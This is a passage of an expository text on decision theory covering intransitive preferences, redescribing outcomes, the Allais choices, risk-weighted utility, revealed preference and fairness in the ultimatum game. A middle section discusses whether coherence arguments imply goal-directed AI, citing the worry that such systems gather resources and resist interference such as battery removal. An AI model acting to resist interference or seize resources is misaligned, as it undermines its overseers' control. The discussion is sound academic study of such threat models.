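The cycle has gone, and the numbers 4, 3, 2 and 1 represent the ranking.

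*External Norms and Rationality of Choice* (Bossert and Suzumura, 2008) quotes another of Sen's examples, which involves no cycle. A woman at a dinner table leaves the last apple in the basket and goes without. If the basket had held two apples, she would have taken one. Her choices violate a different consistency condition, that an option chosen from a larger set should still be chosen when another option is removed. Sen sees nothing inconsistent in her behaviour. He argues that nobody can tell whether choices are consistent without looking at something outside them, such as the chooser's objectives, values or norms. This is a problem for behaviourists, who hoped to infer preferences from choices alone.

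In other cases an extra option gives the chooser information. Sen imagines someone who accepts an acquaintance's invitation to tea, but who would have stayed at home if the acquaintance had offered a choice of tea or cocaine. The offer of cocaine changes what he believes about the acquaintance. Tea with someone who keeps cocaine is plainly a different outcome from tea with someone who doesn't, so few people would object to listing them separately.

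Bossert and Suzumura prefer to leave the options as they are and treat a norm as a limit on what someone may choose. They strike out whatever the norm forbids, such as the last apple, and then ask whether the person's choices among the remaining options fit a single ranking. If we strike out the big apple whenever the only other fruit is the small one, the polite guest ranks the big apple above the orange and the orange above the small apple. That may be closer to how he sees it, since he would still enjoy the big apple if manners allowed.

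### Maurice's holiday

John Broome's example of a reasonable-looking cycle is a man called Maurice, who is deciding how to spend his holiday. Filipović (2024), in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, sets out Maurice's reasons:

- He prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, because cities bore him.
- He prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering, because mountains frighten him.
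- He prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because it would be cowardly to stay at home when he could be climbing.

Maurice doesn't think it cowardly to choose Rome over the mountains, since a trip to Rome is a cultured thing to do. Cowardice matters only when he compares home with mountaineering. Staying at home is therefore two outcomes for him, and his ranking is

home, having turned down Rome > Rome > mountaineering > home, having turned down mountaineering

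This ranking is transitive. Filipović points out that such cases are easy to construct. They require only someone who cares about at least two things, one of which matters in some comparisons but not in others.

Redescription makes Maurice consistent, but someone like the dean can still take his money. Suppose he has booked a mountaineering trip. He pays a little to swap it for Rome, and then a little more to stay at home. A travel agent then offers him the mountains again. He thinks refusing would be cowardly, so he pays a third time and ends up with the trip he started with.

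Broome replies that this trick is unfair. Maurice had paid for a holiday at home that was not cowardly, and the agent's offer turned it into a cowardly one. Broome compares this to stealing a man's shirt and selling it back to him, which would not show that the man was irrational. Filipović objects that the agent has no secret knowledge and deceives nobody, so this is the kind of trading that consistent preferences were supposed to protect people from. Broome seems right about Maurice, who does lose something when the offer arrives. But his reply also makes it hard for defenders of transitivity to use the threat of exploitation to show that redescribed preferences must be transitive. Money pumps work by trading things that people can hand back and forth, such as tickets and contracts, and nobody can hand over "home, having turned down Rome" once the mountains are on offer.

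### The Allais choices

Economists have also used redescription to defend the independence condition, which the French economist Allais challenged in 1953. In his example, which Faria (2016), in *Time, Hope, and Independence*, works through, people choose first between a and b and then between c and d. The prizes depend on which of 100 tickets someone draws:

| Option | 89 of the tickets | 10 of the tickets | 1 ticket |
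|---|---|---|---|
| a | £1 million | £1 million | £1 million |
| b | £1 million | £5 million | nothing |
| c | nothing | £1 million | £1 million |
| d | nothing | £5 million | nothing |

Many people prefer a to b because a makes them rich for certain. They also prefer d to c because they will probably win nothing either way and might as well try for the larger prize.

No utility function allows both preferences. Write u(0), u(1) and u(5) for the utilities of winning nothing, £1 million and £5 million. Someone who maximises expected utility and prefers a to b must have

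u(1) > 0.89 × u(1) + 0.10 × u(5) + 0.01 × u(0),

and subtracting 0.89 × u(1) from both sides gives

0.11 × u(1) > 0.10 × u(5) + 0.01 × u(0).

If she also prefers d to c, then

0.10 × u(5) + 0.90 × u(0) > 0.11 × u(1) + 0.89 × u(0),

and subtracting 0.89 × u(0) from both sides gives

0.10 × u(5) + 0.01 × u(0) > 0.11 × u(1).

This is the opposite of the earlier result. If you cover the table's column for the 89 tickets, a looks exactly like c and b exactly like d. Independence requires people to ignore that column, because it is the same for both options in each choice.

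A defender of expected utility can reply that the table leaves something out. Someone who chooses b and draws the losing ticket has nothing, and knows that she could have been a millionaire for certain. Someone who chooses d and wins nothing has turned down only an 11% chance of a million, so she has much less to regret. Suppose the regret lowers the utility of winning nothing from b by an amount s. Then preferring a to b requires only

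0.11 × u(1) > 0.10 × u(5) + 0.01 × (u(0) − s),

which is compatible with preferring d to c as long as s is large enough.

The regret may have to be very large. If winning nothing has a utility of 0, £1 million a utility of 1 and £5 million a utility of 2, then a is worth 1 and b is worth 1.09 − 0.01 × s, so she prefers a only if s is more than 9. The regret would have to be more than nine times as bad as winning a million is good, because it has only a 1% chance of occurring. If £5 million is hardly better to her than £1 million, with a utility of 1.15, then s only has to exceed 0.5. Faria describes another version that adds a bonus for certainty to the sure million. With the original numbers, that bonus only has to exceed 0.09, because she gets it whichever ticket she draws.

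Faria doubts that certainty belongs in the outcomes. People are attracted to a because it pays the same on every ticket, and no single ticket can have that property. According to Faria, Broome replies that the certainty affects how people feel whichever ticket comes up. But some people care about how a choice is made for reasons other than their feelings. The economist Peter Diamond described a choice between giving a benefit to one person outright and tossing a coin to decide which of two people gets it. One person benefits either way, but most people think the coin toss is better because it is fair. Broome at first argued that unfairness could still be part of the outcome, even though it depends on what might have happened instead, just as a ship can be flammable even if it sinks without ever burning. Faria notes that he later changed his mind about Diamond's example.

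Redescribing outcomes can also conflict with Leonard Savage's version of the theory, which assumes that, for every outcome, the agent can rank an option that produces it no matter what happens. If the outcome is "£1 million, after worrying that I would get nothing", an option certain to produce it would leave the agent nothing to worry about. Broome acknowledges that such an option seems impossible and may have no place in anyone's preferences. He replies that people could still be maximising expected utility, even if Savage's proof that they do so needs this assumption.

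### Changing the rule instead of the outcomes

The philosopher Lara Buchak keeps the outcomes of the Allais choices as they are and changes how people weigh risk. In *Risk and Rationality* (2013), she starts from another way of calculating expected utility. Take the utility of the worst outcome an option could bring, then add each possible improvement, multiplied by the probability of doing at least that well. Buchak's change is to apply a risk function r to each probability first. For an option with three possible outcomes, whose utilities from worst to best are u₁, u₂ and u₃, the value is

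u₁ + r(probability of at least u₂) × (u₂ − u₁) + r(probability of u₃) × (u₃ − u₂).

If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², the agent gives less weight to improvements that she might not get. With utilities of 0, 1 and 2 for the three prizes, she values the options like this:

- a: 1
- b: 0.99² × 1 + 0.10² × 1 = 0.9901
- c: 0.11² × 1 = 0.0121
- d: 0.10² × 2 = 0.02

She prefers a to b and d to c, and none of the outcomes includes regret. An expected-utility maximiser with the same utilities would choose b and d.

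Buchak complains, in a passage that Faria quotes, that redescription "breaks the connection" between what someone chooses in one situation and in very similar ones. If a theorist can add regret to an outcome whenever a choice surprises him, no choice can prove him wrong. Buchak's rule is easier to test. With the risk function r(p) = p², for example, someone makes both Allais choices only if her utility for £5 million is between 1.21 and 2.99, on a scale where nothing is 0 and £1 million is 1. A theorist who estimated her risk function and utilities from other gambles could therefore turn out to be wrong. So could a theorist who estimated how strongly she feels regret and kept to that estimate, so the complaint applies only to regret added after the fact.

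Buchak's rule violates independence, so Gustafsson's arguments for independence count against her rule. The rule also gives every option a single number, which makes preferences transitive, so it does not help with the cases of Maurice and the polite guest.

### The emptiness problem

Filipović compares Maurice with Herb, who wants to buy shares in a car maker and cares only about a high return. Herb prefers Fiat to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen and Volkswagen to Fiat. Oddly, he hates the idea of buying Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen, or Volkswagen when the alternative is Renault, but he likes the idea of buying Fiat when the alternative is Renault.

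Redescription works as well for Herb as it did for Maurice:

Fiat when offered Renault > Renault > Volkswagen > Fiat when offered Volkswagen

It works for anyone. Take any cycle in which someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Split A into two outcomes, according to what else was on offer, and the preferences become

A when offered B > B > C > A when offered C

Broome's emptiness problem is that the transitivity condition rules out nothing if people can always redescribe their options in this way. In a 1952 passage that Faria quotes, the economist Paul Samuelson admitted that people could call his theories "irrefutable and meaningless" if he answered every counterexample by adding more dimensions.

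Bossert and Suzumura's method raises the same problem. They place almost no limits on what a norm can forbid, so an observer could invent one that forbids everything except what the person chose. They say they are not recommending arbitrary norms, but their mathematics allows them.

### From moderate to extreme

Broome used the emptiness problem to attack the moderate Humeans, who hold that only combinations of preferences can be irrational. Mamou reconstructs his argument in seven steps, which come to this:

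1. Rational preferences are transitive.
2. Maurice's preferences among home, Rome and mountaineering seem rational, but they form a cycle.
3. Maurice does not really violate transitivity, because staying at home is two different outcomes for him.
4. If people can split outcomes however they like, nobody ever violates transitivity, and the condition is empty.
5. To prevent this, reason must either forbid some of the splits or sometimes require people to be indifferent between the outcomes that result.
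6. A moderate Humean cannot accept either restriction.
7. So a moderate Humean has to allow any pattern of preferences at all, which makes her an extreme Humean.

The sixth step is the most important. To stop Herb from counting Fiat as two different options, someone has to tell him that buying Fiat when the alternative is Renault is no better than buying Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen. That means calling a particular preference irrational, but Humeans think people can prefer anything to anything, provided it fits with their other preferences. Broome concludes that a moderate Humean "must either become extreme or cease to be a Humean".

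Broome's conclusion is about what he calls practical preferences, those between things a person could actually choose between. Reason might still constrain what people would prefer in situations that could never arise, but he thinks this would be little help to someone who wanted decision theory to guide action.

A Humean can still criticise Herb without appealing to transitivity, by using the rule about means and ends from *Can a Humean be moderate?*. If Herb really wants only a high return, he should rank the shares by how much he expects them to pay. The other shares on offer do not change what Fiat will pay, so given his aim, he has no reason to care about them. A second Herb, who cares about these pairings for their own sake, is harder to criticise. He has no further end for his choices to serve, so a Humean who wants to call him irrational can appeal only to consistency.

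### Restricting which differences count

Broome accepts the non-Humean option. Under his rule, two outcomes count as distinct if and only if they differ in a way that would make it rational to prefer one to the other. He calls such a difference a justifier. If it is cowardly to stay at home after turning down the mountains, then doing so is worse than staying at home without having turned them down, and Maurice may treat the two as different outcomes. Herb may not make a similar distinction between Fiat shares, because having been on a list with Renault makes them no better or worse.

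Broome's rule also applies to Parfit's man who ignores pain on future Tuesdays. If the day of the week does not make it rational to prefer one pain to another, then an agony on Tuesday and the same agony on Wednesday count as the same outcome. The man's preferences are then inconsistent, because he prefers the Tuesday agony to a twinge on Wednesday, and the twinge to the Wednesday agony. Parfit would welcome this verdict, but it depends on the judgement that the day of the week cannot justify such a preference, which Humeans reject. The rule makes unreasonable preferences inconsistent, but it adds no new reason to think them unreasonable.

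Filipović objects that the rule is hard to apply, and changes the story about Maurice to show this. If Maurice stays at home, he will watch a documentary about mountains, and he would feel silly doing that after refusing to go and see some. So he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, for a reason that has nothing to do with cowardice. We can hardly decide whether feeling silly makes the outcome worse in the way the rule requires without first deciding whether Maurice is right to let a rejected option affect how he feels about his evening, and we were supposed to use the rule to decide that. If we accept silliness, we need to explain why we don't accept Herb's hatred, which is also an unpleasant feeling about a particular alternative.

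This objection shows only that Broome needs a theory of what is good for people. A Humean will reject any such theory from the start. Others may accept this requirement, since most of us are confident about the cowardice and car share cases, even if we are unsure about the documentary.

Filipović also asks why Maurice should obey a rule that makes him ignore something he cares about. Obeying it will not help him do better by his own standards. Broome holds that the transitivity of "better than" is a truth of logic, like the fact that if Carl is taller than Bob and Bob is taller than Ann, then Carl is taller than Ann. But even if Broome is right, that does not explain why Maurice's preferences should follow what is better instead of what matters to him.

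### Leaving it to the chooser

The philosopher James Dreier tried to save moderate Humeanism in 1996 by asking people about choices that cannot arise. Maurice's new ranking puts staying home after turning down only Rome above visiting Rome, and visiting Rome above mountaineering. Transitivity then requires him to prefer that way of staying home to mountaineering. He can never face this choice, because if he could go mountaineering, staying home would mean turning that down too. But he can imagine it by asking himself whether he would rather stay home than climb a mountain if staying home were not cowardly. If he would, his preferences are transitive, but if he would still rather climb, they really do form a cycle.

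Dreier's test can also count circular choices made by accident as irrational. If Maurice had never noticed the cycle, or did not care that staying home meant turning down the mountains, Dreier would call his preferences irrational. Many people who find that they have chosen in a circle would probably say they had made a mistake, rather than claim that Fiat becomes a different investment when somebody mentions Volkswagen.

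Mamou argues that reasonable people can fail the test. His example is Mauricette, who makes the same choices as Maurice for different reasons. She loves skiing, so she prefers the mountains to home, and she loves Rome even more. But she gets homesick in Rome if she could have stayed at home, so she prefers home to Rome. If asked whether she would rather be at home, having turned down only Rome, than in the mountains, she may well say no. She would then fail a test that Maurice passes, though she seems just as reasonable. But she fails only because the test splits the outcome of staying at home, when her feelings are about Rome. If we split Rome instead, she can pass by saying that she would prefer Rome to home if it did not make her homesick. Mamou sees that Dreier could extend the test in this way, but objects that people would then have to check a great many imaginary comparisons before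 they could call themselves rational.

A more serious objection is that the second Herb also passes Dreier's test. Filipović points out that Herb can sincerely say he would prefer a Fiat when the alternative is a Renault both to a Volkswagen and to a Fiat when the alternative is a Volkswagen, so Dreier has to count him as rational. Dreier can reply that the test isn't empty, since some people do fail it. But those people could pass if they had the right imaginary preferences, even if their actual choices stayed exactly the same. So the test never rules out a pattern of choices, as Broome said.

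Mamou thinks decision theorists should not be trying to solve this problem. They assume that a description of a choice already includes everything the agent finds relevant, and then ask whether her preferences are consistent under that description. Maurice can say that cowardice matters to him, which makes his preferences transitive, or that it doesn't, which makes them cyclic, but he can't say both. On this view, moderate Humeanism is a claim about preferences over options that have already been described, so moderate Humeans can accept restrictions on how people describe them. Those restrictions would come from a separate theory of representation.

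Mamou applies this to an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman about a disease that threatens 600 people. Most people would rather save 200 of them for certain than take a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. But when the certain option is described as 400 people dying, most prefer the gamble. The numbers of survivors are the same in both versions, so psychologists usually call these answers inconsistent. Mamou points out that this assumes people care only about how many live and die, and that "being saved" and "not dying" mean the same to them. That assumption seems reasonable here, since few people would defend their answers by saying that the wording mattered to them, but it doesn't follow from the consistency conditions.

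Requiring one complete description of the options does stop Herb from saying today that the alternative on offer matters to him, then ignoring it tomorrow when it becomes inconvenient. But Filipović objects that the second Herb always finds the alternative relevant. A complete description of his options must therefore include it, and his preferences are then transitive. More generally, anyone who sincerely prefers A in one comparison and not in another probably sees some relevant difference between the comparisons. If the agent's own interests decide both how to describe the options and how to rank them, the description and the ranking will seldom conflict.

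This is a problem for Mamou's separate theory of representation. If the theory counts every difference the agent finds relevant, it cannot exclude the second Herb. Overruling him requires claiming that some differences are not worth caring about. Mamou concedes that an argument against Humeans might still succeed at this earlier stage. He is probably right that the formal theory alone does not refute moderate Humeanism, but a moderate Humean who wants to call the second Herb inconsistent still has to answer Broome's challenge in the theory of representation.

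### Giving up transitivity in some domains

Filipović prefers not to split the outcomes. He describes options as things people can choose whatever else is on offer, such as a week at home or a week in Rome. An option's history can still matter, so $100 that a person stole differs from $100 that someone gave her, because she could end up with either regardless of the alternatives. But he counts cowardice as one of Maurice's reasons for ranking the options, not as part of the options themselves. Maurice's preferences therefore form a cycle, but Filipović thinks they can still be rational because rationality requires transitivity only in some domains.

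Maurice still has to choose a holiday. Filipović suggests that if all three are acceptable to him, he can take whichever comes up first and stop looking, which the economist Herbert Simon called satisficing. Someone who does this won't keep swapping options, or pay to swap them, even if his preferences are intransitive. Filipović also draws on the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer, who judges a decision rule by how accurate and fast it is in a particular environment, and by how little information it needs. By these criteria, a simple rule that ignores consistency can sometimes do better than an elaborate calculation.

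Filipović adds evidence that inconsistency does little harm in practice. Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig reviewed more than 100 studies of people who violated the usual consistency conditions and found no evidence that anyone had turned them into money pumps. This may only mean that few people try to exploit them, and Filipović accepts that it does not refute the money pump argument. But it suggests that the argument gives Maurice little practical reason to change.

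The proposal avoids the emptiness problem, because anyone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A now has intransitive preferences, whatever he says about them. But it needs some way to tell where transitivity applies. Herb's preferences depend on what he is comparing, just as Maurice's do, so that dependence cannot be what makes Maurice's cycle acceptable. Filipović could say that investors should be judged by their returns, which gives a standard for the Herb who wants money. It is much less clear what counts as good performance in choosing a holiday, unless it means getting what Maurice wants, which is in dispute. Satisficing doesn't settle this either, because if Maurice takes the first acceptable holiday, his preferences among the three make no difference to what he does. Filipović calls his proposal a brief draft and leaves it to others to work out which rules suit which situations. They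 will have to decide which goals count in each domain, a judgement much like the one Broome needed about cowardice.

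## If any behaviour maximises some utility function, does the model say anything?

The investor Herb could make a circle of share purchases consistent by treating what else was on offer as part of each option. A similar construction gives a utility function to anything that acts, including machines that nobody thinks want anything. If every possible pattern of behaviour maximises some utility function, knowing that an agent has one doesn't seem to help us predict what it will do.

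### A robot that only twitches

An agent's history is everything that has happened to it so far, including its own actions, and its policy is the rule that gives its next action for each history. For any policy at all, we can define a utility function over complete histories:

U(history) = 1 if every action in the history is the one the policy prescribes, and 0 otherwise.

An agent that follows the policy gets 1 whatever else happens, and no history scores higher than 1. So the agent maximises expected utility.

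Suppose a robot lies on the floor and twitches once a second, whatever happens around it. Its utility function U is 1 for histories in which it only twitches and 0 for all others, so it maximises U perfectly. If someone starts to unscrew its battery, it goes on twitching. A robot whose utility increased with the number of twitches would have a reason to stop them, because it can't twitch without a battery. This robot has no such reason, because guarding the battery would reduce U to 0.

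Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, uses a construction of this kind against the argument that advanced AI systems will maximise expected utility to avoid exploitation, and will therefore be dangerous. Shah replies that the familiar dangers come from systems that pursue goals, for example by gathering resources and resisting interference. A system can have a utility function without doing any of this, so having one does not imply that the system pursues goals.

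The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem is so weak here because most of its conditions are about lotteries. Shah imagines an observer who knows an agent's whole policy in a world without chance. The observer sees only which history the agent brings about, and only the transitivity condition still applies. The observer can satisfy it by putting that history at the top of the agent's ranking.

Shah uses this argument only against the claim that intelligence by itself implies having goals. He treats the claim that people are likely to build AI systems with goals as a separate one.

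### Preferences behind the behaviour

Grace (2021) gives the main reply in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*. Grace accepts that consistency rules out no behaviour, but points out that it could still make some behaviour more likely. For example, a forecast of rain makes your neighbour more likely to take his umbrella, even though he might still leave it at home.

She also argues that an agent is not consistent just because an observer can invent a utility function that fits its behaviour. In her example, a shopping assistant program agrees to buy its owner a gym membership for $5 a week. It then upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, and finally accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The owner now pays $6 a week for less access than the $5 membership gave. If the program is actually driven by a liking for gym memberships,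 better memberships and money, and weighs these differently each time, then it has wasted money by its own standards. The program or its makers then have a reason to fix it, even though an observer could say that it wanted exactly this sequence of deals.

Grace expects such repairs to be small. A creature that treats a red ball as worth anything between ten and fifteen blue balls will probably settle on about twelve, and is unlikely to start wanting something unrelated, such as riding a dolphin. It then wastes fewer balls and gets more of what it already wanted. If so, pressure towards consistency would usually push creatures to pursue their goals effectively.

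This reply needs preferences to be something other than patterns of choice, so a strict behaviourist cannot use it. Grace defends the distinction with two couples sitting in parked cars. One couple is enjoying the view, and the other can't agree whether to drive to the mountains or the sea. Neither car is moving, but we expect the second to move once the argument is over. That seems a good reason to look inside an agent when we can. But if the twitching robot has nothing like a preference inside it, the distinction gives us no reason to expect anything new from it, as Grace concedes. She doesn't claim to know how strong the pressure is in other cases, and people still make the Allais choices after hundreds of thousands of years of evolution.

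Other defenders of the original argument appeal to training. Engineers usually reward a system for its results, so a system that went round in circles would score badly, and training would remove any preference it had for doing so. This is plausible, but it assumes that the agent cares about results, which the theorem does not. The evidence for that assumption has to come from how engineers build and train AI systems, and Shah can accept all of it.

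### Piper's dilemma

In *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, the philosopher Adrian Piper makes a similar complaint about the claim that everything people do maximises their utility. Humeans refuse to rule out any ultimate end, so an observer can always say that a person wanted to do something for its own sake. The theory then covers all behaviour, but it is empty. Excluding some ends would give the theory content, but it would no longer cover everything people do, because some behaviour would fail to maximise utility.

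Piper argues that a person can never fail to maximise utility if we reorder her ends after each action so that whatever she just did mattered most. A defender of the model might reply that it rules out acting against one's own ranking, as someone apparently does when she ranks her health above her career but works until she collapses. But if we then reorder her ends to put her career first, her behaviour counts as maximising after all.

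Suppose instead that the ranking places real limits on what she may do, and that maximising utility is an end everyone has and that outranks all others. Piper thinks this is inconsistent. Saying that an end outranks the others means that giving it up would be a greater loss than giving them up, which assumes that a person could give it up. But if the end is universal, nobody can. Nor can anyone justify the end by pointing out that pursuing it maximises utility.

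The charge of inconsistency affects only people who treat utility as a goal, not those who use it to summarise preferences. Piper allows that an observer might still use the principle to judge other people's actions. The charge of emptiness is much harder to avoid because it also applies to utility as a summary of preferences.

Piper does not object to the theory as an account of investment or insurance, and she leaves open which ends a restricted version should exclude. She suggests that readers who would not let a rational maximiser buy body parts from the poor for 50 cents and sell them for $50,000 should have some sympathy with her view. A Humean will reply that this trader is wicked but rational. The theory can have content without condemning anyone's ends if we decide what utility may depend on before looking at what people do.

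### What a shopper's purchases can reveal

Economists do this when they assume that a shopper's utility depends only on how much of each good she takes home, and that more is better. Suppose she buys basket A when she could have afforded basket B. Economists say that she has revealed a preference for A over B. They also link such preferences into chains, as transitivity allows. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, states the condition they then impose, known as the generalised axiom of revealed preference, or GARP:

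If she has revealed a preference for A over B, directly or through a chain, she never buys B when A would have cost strictly less.

Afriat's theorem, which the economist Sydney Afriat published in 1967, connects this condition with utility. A finite list of purchases satisfies GARP if and only if some utility function over baskets rises with the quantity of each good and gives each basket she bought at least as high a number as any other she could have afforded at the time. We can always choose this function to be continuous and concave, which means roughly that it has no jumps and that extra amounts matter less and less. Without the assumption that more is better, a function that gave every basket the same number would fit any purchases.

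Some shoppers fail the test. One Saturday, honey costs $2 a jar and jam costs $1, and a woman buys four jars of honey and one of jam. The next Saturday the prices are the other way round, and she buys one jar of honey and four of jam:

| | Prices (honey, jam) | Basket bought | Cost | Cost of the other week's basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First week | (2, 1) | (4, 1) | $9 | $6 |
| Second week | (1, 2) | (1, 4) | $9 | $6 |

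Each week she could have bought the other week's basket and had $3 left, enough for one more jar of each kind. In the first week, then, she could have had (2, 5), which is more of both goods than (1, 4). If u is her utility function,

u(4, 1) ≥ u(2, 5) > u(1, 4).

In the second week she could have had (5, 2), so

u(1, 4) ≥ u(5, 2) > u(4, 1).

No function can satisfy both lines. Economists also measure how far someone is from satisfying GARP. They treat a basket as affordable only if it cost at most some fraction of what the person spent, and find the largest fraction at which the contradictions disappear. Here that fraction is two thirds. Andrews suggests using such scores to test and train language models, because one can generate endless shopping problems without knowing any right answers. Andrews points out that passing would not show that a model's aims were good. A pass also means little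 if failure was impossible. If prices had stayed the same and only the woman's budget had changed, she would have satisfied GARP whatever she spent it on.

### A taste for expensive things

The woman bought more of whichever good cost more, so perhaps she likes expensive things. Suppose she values each jar at the square of its price. In the first week, a jar of honey is worth 4 and a jar of jam 1, so her basket is worth 4 × 4 + 1 = 17. She could not have done better with $9, because shops don't sell part of a jar. The same is true of her second basket. Her purchases maximise a utility function after all, if that function can depend on prices.

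This particular function could be wrong. If honey cost $3 and jam $1, it predicts that she would spend her $9 on three jars of honey and no jam. But if we allow utility to depend on prices in any way, we can give her a separate ranking of baskets for each pair of prices. Then purchases at different prices can never conflict, and GARP forbids almost nothing, which is Broome's emptiness problem for consistency conditions again.

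Letting utility depend on prices also invalidates some useful inferences. Economists usually reason that a price change leaves someone no worse off if she can still afford what she bought before. But if she enjoys honey less when it is cheap, a price cut could leave her worse off even if she buys the same amount.

Restrictions on histories involve a similar trade-off. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, observe that the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions alone allow an agent to rank whole histories in any order, as if they were unrelated. One condition they add is that earlier events do not affect how the agent ranks the possible futures from its current state. The twitching robot can still meet this condition by valuing each twitch for its own sake. A much stronger condition, that only the first and last states of the world count, rules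 out valuing the twitches themselves because they happen in between.

But it would also exclude some ordinary preferences. Grace jokes that an airline might claim to have money-pumped someone who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home. If only the first and last states count, the airline is right, because the traveller is back where she started with less money. We could count her memories of Paris as part of the final state, but then we have to decide whether to count the robot's record of its twitches too.

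### Keeping tastes fixed

In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (1977), George Stigler and Gary Becker suggested another restriction, that economists should assume tastes don't change over time and hardly differ between people. An economist who accepts this can't explain a surprising purchase by saying that the buyer's tastes are unusual or have changed. The explanation has to be some difference in prices, incomes, knowledge or skills.

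People who listen to a lot of music often come to want more of it, which seems hard for Stigler and Becker to explain. They say that people want the enjoyment, and that practice makes them better at getting it. Suppose a beginner needs an hour of listening to get one unit of enjoyment, and an experienced listener needs twenty minutes. Both may want enjoyment equally, but the experienced listener gets more of it because each unit takes him less time. Whether he also spends more hours listening depends on how strongly he responds to the shorter time per unit.

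This approach would explain the woman's honey purchases by a belief or a circumstance instead of a taste for expensive things. If she takes a high price as a sign of quality, letting her taste the honey from unlabelled jars should end the pattern. If she serves honey and jam to guests she wants to impress, we would expect her to shop differently when she plans to eat alone. These explanations are better than a utility function that contains the prices, because a test could show either one to be wrong.

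Stigler and Becker's approach depends on good evidence about people's circumstances. If an economist can explain any behaviour by assuming an unobserved skill, the theory is as empty as one that explains any behaviour by assuming a taste. The assumption that tastes are the same everywhere may also be false. Different circumstances may explain why employees in some countries reported far more lost wallets than employees in others, but somebody would have to find those circumstances. The assumption makes more sense as a rule for researchers, to keep looking for differences in circumstances, than as a finding about people.

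### Shorter than a list of the behaviour

A utility function is also informative if it is much shorter than a list of what the agent does and predicts choices that nobody used to construct it. In the holiday example, the numbers 1 for Cardiff, 3/4 for Bangkok and 0 for Amsterdam came from a single comparison. They predict that the woman would give up Bangkok for an 80% chance of Cardiff, with Amsterdam as the alternative, but not for a 70% chance. They also predict her choice between any other two lotteries over the three cities. If she refuses the 80% chance, the numbers are wrong. With ten cities there are 45 pairs, and ten numbers are enough to predict her choice in every pair and between any two of the infinitely many lotteries over those cities.

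The utility function that gives 1 to whatever the policy prescribes doesn't help predict the agent's next action, because using it requires already knowing the policy. A policy written out in full can also be enormous. With two possible actions and two possible observations at each step, there are about 10³⁰ different histories of 50 steps. No physical machine could store an unrelated instruction for each of them, so real agents must have shorter descriptions. But a short description need not mention a goal. For example, "it always twitches" predicts the robot's behaviour perfectly.

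The useful comparison is between the best description of a system's behaviour that mentions a goal and the best one that doesn't. For a chess program, the description with a goal is much better, because "It is trying to win" is short and helps a strong player predict the program's moves in new positions. It is a separate question whether the simplest utility function that fits a person's behaviour also captures what they value.

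Several researchers have tried to quantify this comparison. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) describes a method by Orseau and colleagues that estimates the probability that a system is an agent with a goal rather than a mere device. Suppose that one in ten simple devices would only twitch, and that one in a thousand possible goals would make an agent only twitch. Seeing a robot only twitch would then favour "device" over "agent" by a hundred to one, even though some goals fit its behaviour.

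Xu and Rivera's own measure compares two ways in which a policy might have arisen. Someone might have drawn a reward function at random and then picked a policy that does nearly as well as possible by it, or she might have drawn the policy itself at random. The policy's score is

G = (its probability if drawn by the first method) / (its probability if drawn by the second).

They estimate G by training a program to guess which method produced a policy. If both methods are equally common and the program is 90% sure that a policy came from a reward function, the policy's score is 0.9/0.1 = 9.

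They tried this on 10,000 small artificial worlds, each with ten states and four actions, where the agent could always stay in place. Half the worlds got an optimal policy and the other half a random one. The best clue was whether the policy stayed in place. Policies with high scores did so less often and reached more states. This is the right result for the twitching robot, which should score low because lying on the floor for ever is optimal for few reward functions.

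Their evidence about language models is much weaker. They trained copies of a small model, LLaMA-2-7B, giving some copies feedback on every piece of a text and others on only one randomly chosen piece. A second program could tell from a copy's internal activity which kind of feedback it had received, even when the copies had trained on a different set of maths problems. This shows that the training method leaves a trace in the model, but it is far from showing that the model has a goal.

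*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) also ties agency to successful prediction, and applies the idea to groups. One of its examples is a learning program with two parts, a critic and an actor. The critic estimates how much reward each action will bring, and the actor chooses actions that the critic rates highly. Neither part is trying to get reward, but the pair behaves like a single agent that is. A utility function can therefore predict a system's behaviour even if it describes none of the system's parts.

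Jørgensen and colleagues note that a constant utility function makes anything count as an agent, since any behaviour is optimal for someone who is indifferent to everything. Describing a system this way can't lead to false predictions, because it leads to no predictions. They call an agent non-trivial if its policy would differ in some other circumstances. The twitching robot fails this test, because it would twitch whatever the world was like. The test is still quite weak, because a machine that changed its policy for no reason would pass if we described it as indifferent to everything.

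These measures also depend on which utility functions the researcher considers. Xu and Rivera attached rewards to states and to moves between them. If they had instead given every complete history its own random utility, then in a world without chance every sequence of actions would have been equally likely to be optimal. Every policy would have scored exactly 1, so constant twitching would have been rated as purposeful as any other behaviour.

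## Can a utility function contain promises, principles and sacred values?

Economists have often used utility functions that depend only on a person's own money or goods, and some of the resulting predictions are badly wrong. Adding a concern for fairness corrects several of them. It is less clear whether a utility function can represent people who would not break a promise, or give up a holy place, at any price.

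### Refusing an unfair offer

In the ultimatum game, a proposer suggests how to divide a sum of money with a responder. If the responder accepts, they divide it that way. If she refuses, neither gets anything. A responder who cares only about money will accept any offer above zero, so a proposer who knows this will offer as little as he can.

People rarely play like this. Fehr and Schmidt, in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, compiled results from experiments in several countries. Of 875 offers, 71% gave the responder between 40% and 50% of the money, and fewer than 4% gave her less than 20%. Responders often refused low offers. Large sums made little difference. In one Indonesian experiment, people divided 200,000 rupiah, about three months of their income, and 57% of offers were still between 40% and 50%.

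Fehr and Schmidt explain this with a utility function that contains more than the player's own money. For two players it is

U = own money − a × (how much more the other player gets) − b × (how much less the other player gets).

A difference counts as zero when it runs the other way, so at most one of the two penalties applies. The weight a measures how much a player minds being behind, and b how much she minds being ahead. Fehr and Schmidt assume that b is never larger than a. Suppose a responder's a is 0.5 and there are $10 to divide:

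- Accepting $2 gives her 2 − 0.5 × (8 − 2) = −1.
- Accepting $3 gives her 3 − 0.5 × (7 − 3) = 1.
- Refusing gives her 0, because both players get nothing.

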